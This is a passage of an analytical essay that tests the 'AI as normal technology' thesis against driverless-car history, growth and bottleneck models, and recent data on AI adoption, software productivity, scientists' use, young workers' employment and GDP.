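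The argument about trials is persuasive for medicine but much less so for bookkeeping or programming, where an employer can test an AI system against last year's work in an afternoon. In those jobs, trust, integration and law would delay adoption. The argument is also mainly about how suddenly AI would affect employment. A laboratory milestone that put nobody out of work in its first month could still lead to enormous job losses over the next ten years.

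External limits can change, too. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call bottlenecks the starting point of the analysis rather than the end, and ask whether simulation and better regulation could make drug testing faster. If such reforms succeed, the effects of AI will arrive sooner. Narayanan also wants people to impose some of the limits. He considers a future in which AI systems own and run companies dystopian, even if the systems behave well, and he hopes that policy will prevent it. The prediction of slow change therefore depends partly on governments and firms adopting the limits he recommends.

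### Driverless cars as a test

Narayanan and Kapoor's main modern example is the driverless car. Better software allowed more driving, and more driving produced better data for improving the software. This loop was similar to AlphaZero's self-play, but it took over two decades instead of a few hours. Safety limited how much more driving engineers could allow in each round.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND study, shows how strict this limit can be. If cars cause r deaths per mile, the chance of driving m miles without a death is e^(−rm), which falls to 5% when m is about 3/r. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would therefore have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no more deadly. A better model doesn't reduce the number of miles required, although a larger fleet can cover them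 sooner.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has only recently driven that far. The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June and found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026). Injuries are far more common than deaths, so 270 million miles is enough to measure them well, though the analysis is Waymo's own.

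Waymo's cars now give more than half a million rides a week, up from the 250,000 that Alphabet reported in April 2025. If the average ride is five miles, they carry passengers about 130 million miles a year. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, roughly 25,000 times as far. Matching that would take 14 to 15 doublings, or about 23 years at 19 months per doubling. Growth could easily speed up or slow down, but even a service that doubles every year and a half can take decades to matter nationally if it starts from almost nothing.

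Waymo's expansion has also met setbacks. *Lab vs. Life*, an early commentary on the 2025 essay, noted that Waymo's cars still didn't drive passengers on freeways after about 20 years of development. Waymo later began offering freeway rides, but on November 11, 2026, California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no cars collided, according to the Fortune article. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but continued driving on city streets. Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026) that one of the two recalls had no fix yet.

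Kapoor and colleagues cite driverless cars as a technology that people resist even though it is safer than human drivers. That describes some of the opposition, but the freeway ban followed mistakes in unusual situations. A system can be much safer than people on average and still fail in ways that stop its expansion. Both institutions and the technology's unreliability have slowed the diffusion of driverless cars, as the thesis predicts.

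How well the example of driverless cars applies to other work depends on how much harm a mistake can do and how easily the technology can be copied. A car can kill someone before anyone can intervene, and each new one has to be built and maintained. A faulty translation or computer program often does no harm until someone uses it, so people have time to correct it, and copying the software costs very little. Driverless cars are good evidence of how long adoption will take in surgery or power grids, but for most office work they probably show only the longest it could take.

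### Acemoglu's estimate of 0.7%

Even if AI spreads slowly, its economic effects could be large or small. The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), which relies on Hulten's theorem. Under this theorem, when tasks that account for a small share of an economy's costs become cheaper, total productivity rises by approximately that share multiplied by the percentage saving. For example, making tasks that account for 10% of costs 20% cheaper raises productivity by about 2%.

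Acemoglu estimated that AI could affect 19.9% of tasks, weighted by their value, and that using it would be profitable for 23% of those within ten years. Those tasks make up 4.6% of the economy. He expected AI to cut their labour costs by 27%. Labour accounts for 53.5% of the cost of these tasks, so their total cost would fall by 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the whole decade (0.71% in an earlier version of the paper). After allowing for tasks that are harder for AI to learn, he lowered the estimate to a little over 0.5%.

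The arithmetic is sound, but the inputs reflect the AI of 2023. The 27% is the average result of two experiments with chat assistants. In one, people finished writing tasks 40% faster, and in the other, customer service staff resolved 14% more problems per hour. Neither involved agents that work by themselves. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, where a firm often had to pay for a specialised system, whereas an LLM developer spreads the cost of training over all its customers. The 19.9% derives from Eloundou and colleagues, who also estimated that software built on LLMs could greatly speed up about half of all tasks. Acemoglu's estimate also leaves out faster scientific discovery.

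| Assumptions | Tasks affected | Share worth doing with AI | Labour saving | Cost saving over ten years | Extra productivity growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% | 0.07% |
| AI is profitable for every affected task | 19.9% | 100% | 27% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| It also saves most of the labour | 19.9% | 100% | 80% | 8.5% | 0.9% |
| It also affects half of all tasks | 50% | 100% | 80% | 21.4% | 2.4% |

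The last column assumes that firms keep doing tasks in the same proportions, so a 21.4% fall in costs lets the same resources produce 1/0.786 = 1.27 times as much. The gain in the final row would more than double the economy's usual growth of about 2% a year. This is an extreme case because every firm would have to finish adopting AI within ten years, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt.

Acemoglu's 0.7% is thus best read as a historical estimate of what early chatbots would do. However, even with better inputs, his method limits how large a gain it can estimate. If AI did every task and removed all labour costs, the other 46.5% of costs would remain, and productivity would only slightly more than double. The formula omits any feedback from cheaper production to more machines or faster research, so it can't be used to predict whether such feedback will occur.

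### Why one bottleneck can hold back everything else

Most products require many kinds of work, and more of one can't fully replace another. A hospital with unlimited diagnoses still needs nurses. A simple model captures this by dividing the economy's tasks into two equally weighted kinds, with AI able to do kind A but not kind B. Total output is the harmonic mean of the two:

Y = 2 / (1/A + 1/B)

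If A and B both start at 1, output is 1. Raising A to 2 raises output to 1.33, and raising A to 10 raises it to 1.82. Output never exceeds 2, however large A becomes, because 1/A can't fall below zero. As with faster coding in AI research, unlimited progress in half of all tasks only doubles output.

People can improve on this by changing jobs. Suppose workers start out evenly divided between the two kinds of task, and all of them move to B once AI has taken over A. The amount of B they do then doubles, and the most the economy can produce rises from 2 to 4. That is a good reason to expect people to stay employed while any bottleneck remains, but they will need time to retrain and find new jobs.

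The model also supports the 2025 essay's point that automating something tends to reduce its value. When A is 10 and B is still 1, ten times as many of A's tasks get done, but they account for only 9% of the value of output, and most of the money goes to the remaining human work.

Narayanan finds this pattern in software engineering, which he divides into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering something people can take responsibility for. Writing code was perhaps a third of the job. If agents made it instantaneous and the rest took as long as before, engineers would become only 1.5 times as productive. He thinks the other two parts are, if anything, growing.

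How tight the limit is depends first on the size of the bottleneck. If people have to do a share b of the tasks, and their output of those tasks doesn't change, total output can rise to at most 1/b times its starting level. That is 2 times when b is a half, 10 times when b is a tenth, and 100 times when b is a hundredth. Covering the last few tasks can therefore matter more than getting better at the ones AI already does. The limit also depends on how easily one kind of task can substitute for another. If the model used a geometric mean, √(AB), instead of a harmonic mean, a hundredfold increase in A would raise output tenfold, and output would have no ceiling. Economists don't know which formula best describes work with advanced AI, and using the harmonic mean assumes that substitution is difficult.

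### What changes if AI can do every kind of task

If AI can do both kinds of task, the limit disappears. Raising A and B to 10 raises output to 10, and raising both to 1,000 raises output to 1,000. Whether AI's economic effects have a limit therefore depends on how general it becomes. A superhuman system that cannot do one essential task could have a smaller effect than a system that is only competent but can do them all.

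*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) compares an economy in which some essential tasks remain hard to automate with one in which machines can do everything. In the first, the hard tasks determine the growth rate, even if progress elsewhere is very fast. In the second, the economy can grow without more workers.

Doubling the machinery in an ordinary economy, without adding workers, raises output by only about a quarter. If machines can also do the workers' jobs, doubling the machines doubles output. Suppose that each dollar of machinery produces *a* dollars of output a year, that people reinvest a share *s* of the output, and that a share *d* of the machinery wears out each year. The economy then grows by *sa* − *d* a year. With numbers typical of a rich economy today (*a* = 1/3, *s* = 1/4 and *d* = 5%), growth is only 3.3%. If AI and robots were productive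 enough to earn back their cost in a year (*a* = 1), growth would be 20%, and output would double in just under four years. Full automation means that the number of workers no longer limits growth, but very fast growth also requires machines that are cheap relative to what they produce.

Growth can accelerate further if the machines also do research that raises *a*. If the first doubling of output took ten years and each later one took half as long as the last, output in the model would double infinitely many times within 20 years. This is physically impossible, so energy, materials or slow experiments would eventually limit growth. The model shows only that, before reaching those limits, growth could become much faster than it has ever been.

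In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) find that wages in such models can keep rising indefinitely if there are always harder tasks that only people can do and automation is slow enough. Wages eventually collapse if human abilities have an upper limit and AI reaches it.

General AI that could do only intellectual work would not automate the whole economy. People or machines would still have to lay bricks, care for patients and run laboratory experiments. Until robots could do this physical work, it would limit economic growth, and office workers who moved into it would have to accept its wages. The gap in physical skill that LeCun emphasises therefore matters more for economic growth than for whether LLMs can do most desk jobs.

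### Does any human work stay out of reach?

In the blog post *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) argues that the dispute comes down to whether AI can keep acquiring abilities until it covers the full human range. If it can, almost by definition no jobs will be left for people; otherwise, some will. He has yet to hear a good reason why AI could not learn a given task, since a company can always pay people to be recorded at work and then train AI on the recordings.

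The models' results support his view that generality is important, but his conclusion leaves out how long automation takes. People would experience full automation very differently if it took five years rather than fifty. Recordings are also a weak way to teach judgement, because they show what an expert did but not why she rejected the alternatives.

Even if AI could do every job, it would not necessarily do all of them. If computing power is scarce, firms will use it where it is most valuable and leave some work to people. But wages for that work could still be low. If an AI could do an hour of a lawyer's work for $2, clients would have no reason to pay a person much more for the same work.

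Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people will keep finding new work, much of it specifying what AI should do and supervising it. Narayanan compares the future office worker to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting. This comparison assumes that people are better than AI at deciding what should be done. If AI became better than people at deciding and supervising too, people would keep those jobs only because laws or customers required it. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* makes a related complaint about an interview in which Narayanan seemed to imagine chief executives deferring to AI on most big decisions, since a technology that could make those decisions would be hard to call normal.

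### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

*Lab vs. Life* raises the possibility that AI will adapt itself to the job, whereas firms had to adapt the job to earlier technologies. An electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around itself, but an AI agent can read a company's documents, write the software that connects it to older systems, and explain to employees how to use it. The commentary adds that fast adopters, such as start-ups or countries with few rules, might outcompete everyone else, much as Uber did by disregarding taxi laws.

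Narayanan and Kapoor's best reply is that many of the barriers are coordination problems. American air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the 20th century, despite the obvious drawbacks, and a more capable program would not get the people in charge to agree to replace it. OpenAI also sends its own engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, which suggests that in 2025 AI could not yet be installed without human help.

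But several of the barriers that Narayanan lists are gaps in capability. He says that the next model release won't remove the barriers of reliability, integration with existing systems, unwritten professional knowledge, and regulation. He is right about regulation, but a model that made fewer unpredictable mistakes and learned on the job as a new employee does would lower the other three. Continual learning, the ability that Sutton says is missing, would therefore speed up diffusion as well as make AI more general. The thesis separates capability from diffusion too sharply by treating nearly all the remaining obstacles as independent of how good the models are.

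A related objection is that software spreads faster than machinery. The economic historian Paul David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, explained that factories electrified slowly partly because their owners were unwilling to scrap buildings and equipment that still worked. Most offices have no comparable equipment to replace, and a software update can reach every user overnight. The 2025 guide concedes that instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster, but argues that the change feels much greater than it is because people have to decide whether to use each new capability as soon as they hear of it. The historian of technology Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, likewise thinks people are adopting generative AI in a thoroughly ordinary way.

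Nobody has shown that AI would speed up reorganisation only slightly. If AI halved the time firms need to reorganise, the 40 years that factories took to adapt to electricity would become 20, and a further halving would make it ten. Every stage and speed limit would still exist, but workers would have to adjust within a fraction of a career. The case for gradual effects depends on how long each stage takes. Historical analogies can't determine that, so data on adoption and productivity are a better guide.

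### Could anything refute the thesis?

Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis a very weak claim and say that many readers find it "almost tautological". In their view, accepting it only requires accepting that there is a long chain of causes between a better model and its effects on society, which hardly anyone would deny. The claim that the chain takes decades to play out is far stronger, and it doesn't follow from the existence of the chain.

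This also explains some of the arguments about the name "normal technology". *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts many of their points about benchmarks, reliability and slow institutions, but objects to their using these points to play down AI's impact. Gradual effects don't make a technology normal, because a change that took 30 years and ended with machines doing all the work would still be unlike anything electricity did. From the opposite side, *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, by the education writer Watters (2026), criticises the rhetoric of calling AI normal.

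The exception for discontinuities makes the thesis even harder to refute, because its defenders can attribute any sudden acceleration in AI's effects to a discontinuity. The exception is a reasonable limit on the forecast's scope, since any forecast based on history assumes that the future will resemble the past in some respects. But it means the forecast can't reassure anyone who worries mainly about a discontinuity. To reassure them, Narayanan has to rely on his separate argument that recursive self-improvement would run into limits outside the laboratory.

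Parts of this case are testable. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections, which tournaments can check. A commenter on *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* reports that Narayanan would also change his mind if a general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to track when agents cross the capability thresholds needed for large effects in particular fields. They accept that crossing these thresholds would put much more strain on their claims about non-technological barriers.

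The bottleneck model can also be tested against changes in spending. If human work remains essential, AI should make the automated tasks cheap, and spending should shift towards the tasks that people still do. In software, which Narayanan treats as a leading indicator, demand should grow for engineers who decide what to build and take responsibility for the result. If agents instead took over that work within a few years of taking over the coding, the thesis would have failed in the field that adopted AI first, and the kind of physical danger that slows the adoption of self-driving cars could not explain the failure.

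## Data on adoption, productivity, jobs and growth

Surveys, company records and experiments can show how far AI has changed the economy. Researchers can also use them to check whether LLMs meet the three criteria for a general-purpose technology: wide use, continuing improvement and complementary invention.

### The work that LLMs could speed up

In 2023, few people had used LLMs at work for long, so Eloundou and colleagues estimated the potential reach of LLMs rather than their actual use. They took 19,265 tasks from a US database of 1,016 occupations and had both people and GPT-4 rate them. A task counted as exposed to an LLM alone if ChatGPT could at least halve the time needed without lowering the quality. If ChatGPT couldn't do that but a program built on an LLM could, the task counted as exposed with added software.

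By this standard, about 15% of tasks were exposed to an LLM alone. Adding software raised the share to 47% in the human ratings and 56% in GPT-4's. If all tasks took equally long and AI exactly halved the time for each exposed one, the LLM alone would free 7.5% of working time. Added software, which people still had to build, would raise that to between 23.5% and 28%.

A job can be exposed to AI even if AI can't do it alone. The human raters judged all of a tax preparer's tasks to be exposed, yet in the autumn of 2026 the best model in Surge AI's test passed only 10.8% of its professional tax assignments. These results are compatible because software can halve the time a tax preparer needs and still fail to complete an assignment by itself. The ratings were also rough. The raters knew LLMs well but not most of the jobs, and GPT-4 rated 86 occupations as fully exposed, while people rated only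 15 as fully exposed.

### Who uses AI, and how much

AI use at work is now broad, but a small share of workers get most of the time savings. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 US adults in the summer of 2026 and found that 45% of workers used AI for work at least once a month. A third of workers used it that often and said it saved them an hour or more a week. Only 9% said it saved them eight hours or more, but they accounted for over half of the hours saved. Savings rose steeply with education, income and seniority.

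These answers allow a rough estimate of the total time saved. If 9% of workers save at least eight hours a week each, their savings alone average at least 0.72 hours a week across the whole workforce. If they save 12 hours each on average, that figure rises to 1.08 hours, and the total for all workers must be less than twice that. AI would then save roughly 2% to 5% of a 40-hour week, provided people judge their own savings correctly.

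AI use is far above average in some occupations. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which over 70% of software developers reported using AI every day. Some employers now require employees to use AI. Shopify calls using it effectively "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt the tools. Epoch AI reported in October that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled.

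Official figures for firms have been much lower than those for workers. In mid-2025, about 9% of US firms told the Census Bureau that they had recently used AI to produce goods or services. That figure is old and may have missed employees who used chatbots on their own initiative, but it suggests that individuals adopted AI well before their employers reorganised around it.

LLMs meet the criterion of wide use more clearly than the criterion of deep use. They reached 45% of workers less than four years after ChatGPT's release, which is fast. But someone who asks a chatbot one question a month counts as a user, much as a textile mill counted as electrified once it swapped its steam engine for a motor.

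### A thirteenfold fall in cost each year

The evidence for continuing improvement is much stronger. In *The plunging price of thought*, an Epoch AI report, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, which reduces it to about a thirteenth over a year.

AI is getting 92% cheaper each year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, describe this as four times as fast as the fall for DNA sequencing, six times as fast as for computing, 18 times as fast as for lithium batteries and 54 times as fast as for electricity. If these ratios compare exponential rates, they correspond to yearly falls of about 47% for DNA sequencing, 35% for computing, 13% for batteries and 5% for electricity.

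The rate at which prices fall depends heavily on the test and the score. In January 2025, reaching 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question. That is a 750-fold fall, compared with about 47-fold at the average rate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about threefold a year on one mathematics test to a thousandfold at some levels of performance.

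Users can spend more on AI even as the price of a given score falls. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. Each developer produced about 1.7 times as many code changes at the end of that period as at the start, so the company spent more than ten times as much per change. People respond to cheaper AI by using far more of it, and often by choosing the most capable models instead of the cheapest adequate one.

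### New products, but few signs of new use

Complementary invention is the hardest criterion to measure, because a count of new products doesn't show whether anyone needs them. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses monthly data from four software marketplaces. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, more mildly in Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. MIT Sloan reports that downloads and user reviews did not keep pace with releases.

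A larger share of new apps now fail to reach even a modest audience. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps are poor or people need more time to find them. The marketplaces also don't include software that companies write for their own use, which can be valuable even with only twenty users. Demirer and colleagues cite a similar pattern in publishing, where the number of books released on Amazon tripled between 2022 and 2025 while their average quality fell.

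Science offers better examples. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) catalogued over 2,600 specialised AI models for tasks such as predicting protein structures or weather, and found that other researchers cite them heavily. Scientists use LLMs alongside these models, mainly for analysis, coding and writing. The specialised models are inventions, but many would exist without LLMs. There is therefore good evidence that LLMs make new products easier to create, but much less that those products are already valuable.

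### METR's trials with experienced developers

Surveys of time saved rely on people's judgement of how long the work would have taken without AI. A 2025 METR trial gives a strong reason to doubt that judgement. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each. The researchers randomly assigned nearly every task, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

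Tasks took the developers 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Before starting, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. Economists had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine-learning experts 38%.

The conditions favoured the developers over the AI, because they knew their code extremely well, the projects averaged over a million lines, and reviewers held contributions to high standards. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warned that the result didn't show that AI was useless elsewhere, or even that later models would slow down the same developers. The mistaken self-reports are the more lasting finding, because they cast doubt on surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

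In August 2025, METR began a second trial of newer tools with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Neither estimate is clearly different from zero. The intervals ran from a 38% reduction in task time to a 9% increase for the returning developers, and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones.

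METR considers these results unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

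Withholding tasks like this can hide most of the effect. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks and AI halves the time on five of them. AI saves her 5 hours out of 20, or 25%. If she withholds four of those five tasks, the study includes only six tasks and 12 hours of work, and it measures a saving of one hour, or 8%. For this reason, METR thinks its estimates are probably too low and that developers were faster with AI in early 2026 than a year earlier.

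Timing the work had also become difficult, because developers worked on something else while an agent ran. Giving everyone the same task avoids the problem of withheld work, and METR did this in its November pilot, which compared two Claude models. But the pilot had no group working without AI, and such a group may now be hard to recruit.

### From faster coding to finished software

Field studies follow many more people than METR's trials, but they don't randomly assign who uses AI. One such study, by He and colleagues, covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) at one mid-sized company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit the use of AI tools, so its results are closer to a best case than to an average.

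Monthly pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Almost none of the increase came immediately after the announcement. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with use.

To separate AI's effect from other changes, He and colleagues compared each developer with coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same months. For example, if a developer's output rises 1.5-fold after she adopts AI while her coworkers' output rises 1.2-fold, the estimated effect is 1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25, or a 25% increase. The main estimate was that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use in April 2026. Two stricter methods gave average effects of adoption of only 14% and 18%, though they probably understate an effect that grows over time.

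The extra pull requests seem to have contained real work, since pull requests became larger and more of them added features or fixed bugs. But each reviewer had to handle twice as many. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that software reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers reversed no more changes than before, though some flaws take longer than a few months to cause trouble.

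Demirer and colleagues traced the effect of AI tools from code written to software released, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. The full set of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, multiplied lines of code by 17.3 and commits (saved sets of changes) by 2.8. But developers worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases, the numbered versions meant for users.

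They explain this with a version of the bottleneck model in which people still have to review, combine and release what AI writes. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25, where 0 would mean that neither can replace the other at all. In an economy with two equally weighted kinds of task, that elasticity gives

Y = [½A⁻³ + ½B⁻³]^(−1/3)

With B fixed at 1, output can never exceed 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, however large A becomes. The earlier bottleneck example used a harmonic mean, which corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5 and lets output double at most. Software production therefore looks even more tightly constrained than that example, at least until teams reorganise. The long-run limit should be looser because companies can hire more reviewers and build tools that review.

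Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar result for whole firms. They used records from 718 firms up to March 2026 to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools earlier with firms that adopted them later or never. Agents raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%. The number of completed tasks and projects did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and more changes needed revision.

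Researchers disagree about who benefits. Daniotti and colleagues estimated that AI had raised programmers' productivity by 3.6% by the end of 2024, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. Only experienced programmers gained, although beginners used AI for more of their code. But at the company that He and colleagues studied, gains differed little between junior and senior engineers. Their study is later and covers more capable tools, which may explain part of the difference, but it covers only one firm.

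### Scientists have more ideas than they can test

Research has a similar bottleneck. Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the US and the UK, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Nearly half used it every day, and they put most of the time saved back into research. Many said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. They also said they spent a lot of time checking what AI produced and tended to choose safer questions.

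A scientist who saved seven hours of a 40-hour week (17.5%) and did the same work in the remaining 33 would be 1.21 times as productive, but would not necessarily make 21% more discoveries. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI helps less at the laboratory bench. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that discovery is still limited by the kinds of task AI may not yet do well.

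Usage records avoid errors in self-reports. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who had signed up for a ChatGPT plan. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. After about a third of their requests, scientists followed up to clarify, check or revise the answer, and they did so more often when the task required greater expertise. These records show which tasks scientists use AI for, but not whether they make more discoveries.

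Google and OpenAI took part in these studies and sell the tools, so they have an interest in favourable results. But the growing backlog is not an especially favourable result, and it matches what independent economists found in software.

### Jobs and young workers

Large gains on individual tasks haven't yet caused large job losses at the firms that researchers have followed. Chen and Stratton found no significant effect of AI agents on employment. They can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in a firm's total staff, but only a fall of more than 13.8% in its engineers, so the study could have missed a 10% cut in engineers. In a 2025 study of Danish workers in occupations exposed to chatbots, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no average effect on earnings or hours larger than a percent or two.

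Averages can hide falls in employment among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records to follow US workers by age and occupation. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not fall similarly. The comparison accounts for changes that affected a whole firm at once, such as a general hiring freeze.

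AI is one of several plausible causes. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and firms short of money may stop hiring beginners in these same occupations. The fall also began when most people had access only to chatbots and autocomplete. If AI caused the fall, young workers' prospects should have worsened as agents improved in 2026, including in fields outside technology.

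The review bottleneck suggests how total employment could stay steady while demand for young workers falls. Junior engineers traditionally write much of the simpler code, and senior engineers check it. If AI writes some of this code and creates more to check, demand moves from juniors to seniors. That would help today's experienced staff but leave firms with fewer people learning to become reviewers.

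### AI spending and AI use in GDP

National statistics combine the effects of building AI infrastructure with those of using AI. Building a data centre adds to GDP as soon as construction begins, even if nobody ever uses its computers. Using AI adds to GDP only when it helps people produce more or better goods and services. A firm's ChatGPT subscription, for example, is a business cost and doesn't itself count as extra final output.

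Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025, although it made up only 4% of GDP. He did not subtract imports, and the US imports many of the chips and servers, so the net contribution was smaller. The 92% figure reflects companies' investment in computing and does not measure any resulting gain in productivity.

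Productivity is the better measure of AI's usefulness. Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026) quotes the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who wrote in October that there were "still no signs of AI boosting productivity growth" and that companies outside technology had gained nothing financially. This is an investor's commentary rather than a study, and such data can't support a claim as strong as "zero". But it fits the small gains in finished output that researchers have measured in software.

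Even a real gain would be hard to see so far, because US productivity growth routinely varies by a percentage point from one year to the next. If software development makes up 2% of the economy and AI raises its final output by 30% over four years, in line with the increase in releases, total productivity would rise by about 0.6%, or 0.15 percentage points a year. This calculation uses the same cost-share method as Acemoglu's estimate.

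The hours that workers say they save should be more visible in productivity data. If all the saved time went into extra output, savings of 2% to 5% of working time, built up over four years, would raise annual productivity growth by roughly half a percentage point to more than one point. US labour productivity grew by nearly 3% a year during the internet boom of 1995 to 2004 and by about 1.5% a year in the 15 years after it. If no such gain has appeared, people may be overestimating their savings, spending the time on other things, or producing work that then waits for someone else to check it. The METR trial supports the first explanation, and the studies of software and science support the last.

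### The productivity J-curve

Measured productivity can also fall or stagnate while firms invest successfully. In 2021 Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this pattern the productivity J-curve. Firms adopting a general-purpose technology have to reorganise and retrain workers. This creates a valuable asset, but official statistics count much of the work only as a cost. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms build the asset and too high when they later benefit from it.

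A hypothetical firm of 100 people illustrates the effect. At first, each person doing ordinary work produces one unit a year. For four years, the firm has some of them reorganise its work around AI instead, which gradually makes the rest more productive.

| Year | People reorganising | Output per person doing ordinary work | Measured output | Output if reorganising counts as investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
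| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 6 | 1.02 | 95.9 | 102 |
| 2 | 8 | 1.05 | 96.6 | 105 |
| 3 | 6 | 1.10 | 103.4 | 110 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.16 | 113.7 | 116 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.20 | 120 | 120 |

The fourth column shows what a statistician would normally record. The last column values each person's reorganising work at what that person would otherwise have produced. In the first year, measured output falls by about 4%, although the firm is really 2% better off. In the fourth year, it rises by 10%, although the true gain is about 5.5%. If many of a country's firms were at the first stage, the country would seem to gain nothing from AI.

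Computers followed a similar pattern. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were spreading rapidly while productivity figures were weak, and productivity growth picked up about eight years later. As He and colleagues note in their review of earlier research, computers brought gains only where firms also reorganised work, taught new skills and let staff make more decisions. The company they studied had a similar but smaller delay, taking ten months to reach its target. Its output never fell, however, so only the delay resembles a J-curve.

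The J-curve is a good reason not to treat weak productivity figures as proof that AI has failed, but it is not evidence that gains are coming. A useless technology would produce the same early dip if firms wasted years of effort on it. To tell the difference, economists have to measure the hidden investment directly, for example by recording the hours firms spend on reorganising and retraining, and then check whether the firms that put in more hours later become more productive than the others.

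### Findings that could separate the two views

Most of the data so far fit both the view that AI is a gradual general-purpose technology and the view that LLM-style systems are a route to general AI. The two views differ mainly over how long the present pattern will last.

| Finding | If AI remains a tool with gradual effects | If LLM-style systems are becoming general AI |
|---|---|---|
| The cost of a given score falls quickly | Expected, as for earlier general-purpose technologies | Expected |
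| Coding grows far more than releases | Expected to last until organisations change | Expected only until AI can also test, review and release software |
| A small group of workers saves most of the hours | Expected while most firms keep their old procedures | Expected while using AI well still takes skill |
| Aggregate productivity shows no clear effect | Expected for many years | Expected at first, but not after AI covers the remaining tasks |

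The rapid fall in cost is evidence only against the expectation that AI wouldn't improve, and the weak aggregate figures are evidence only against the expectation that today's models would already have transformed the economy. Tracking the relationship between coding and releases through successive generations of tools could help researchers judge whether large language models are a general-purpose technology or a route to general AI.

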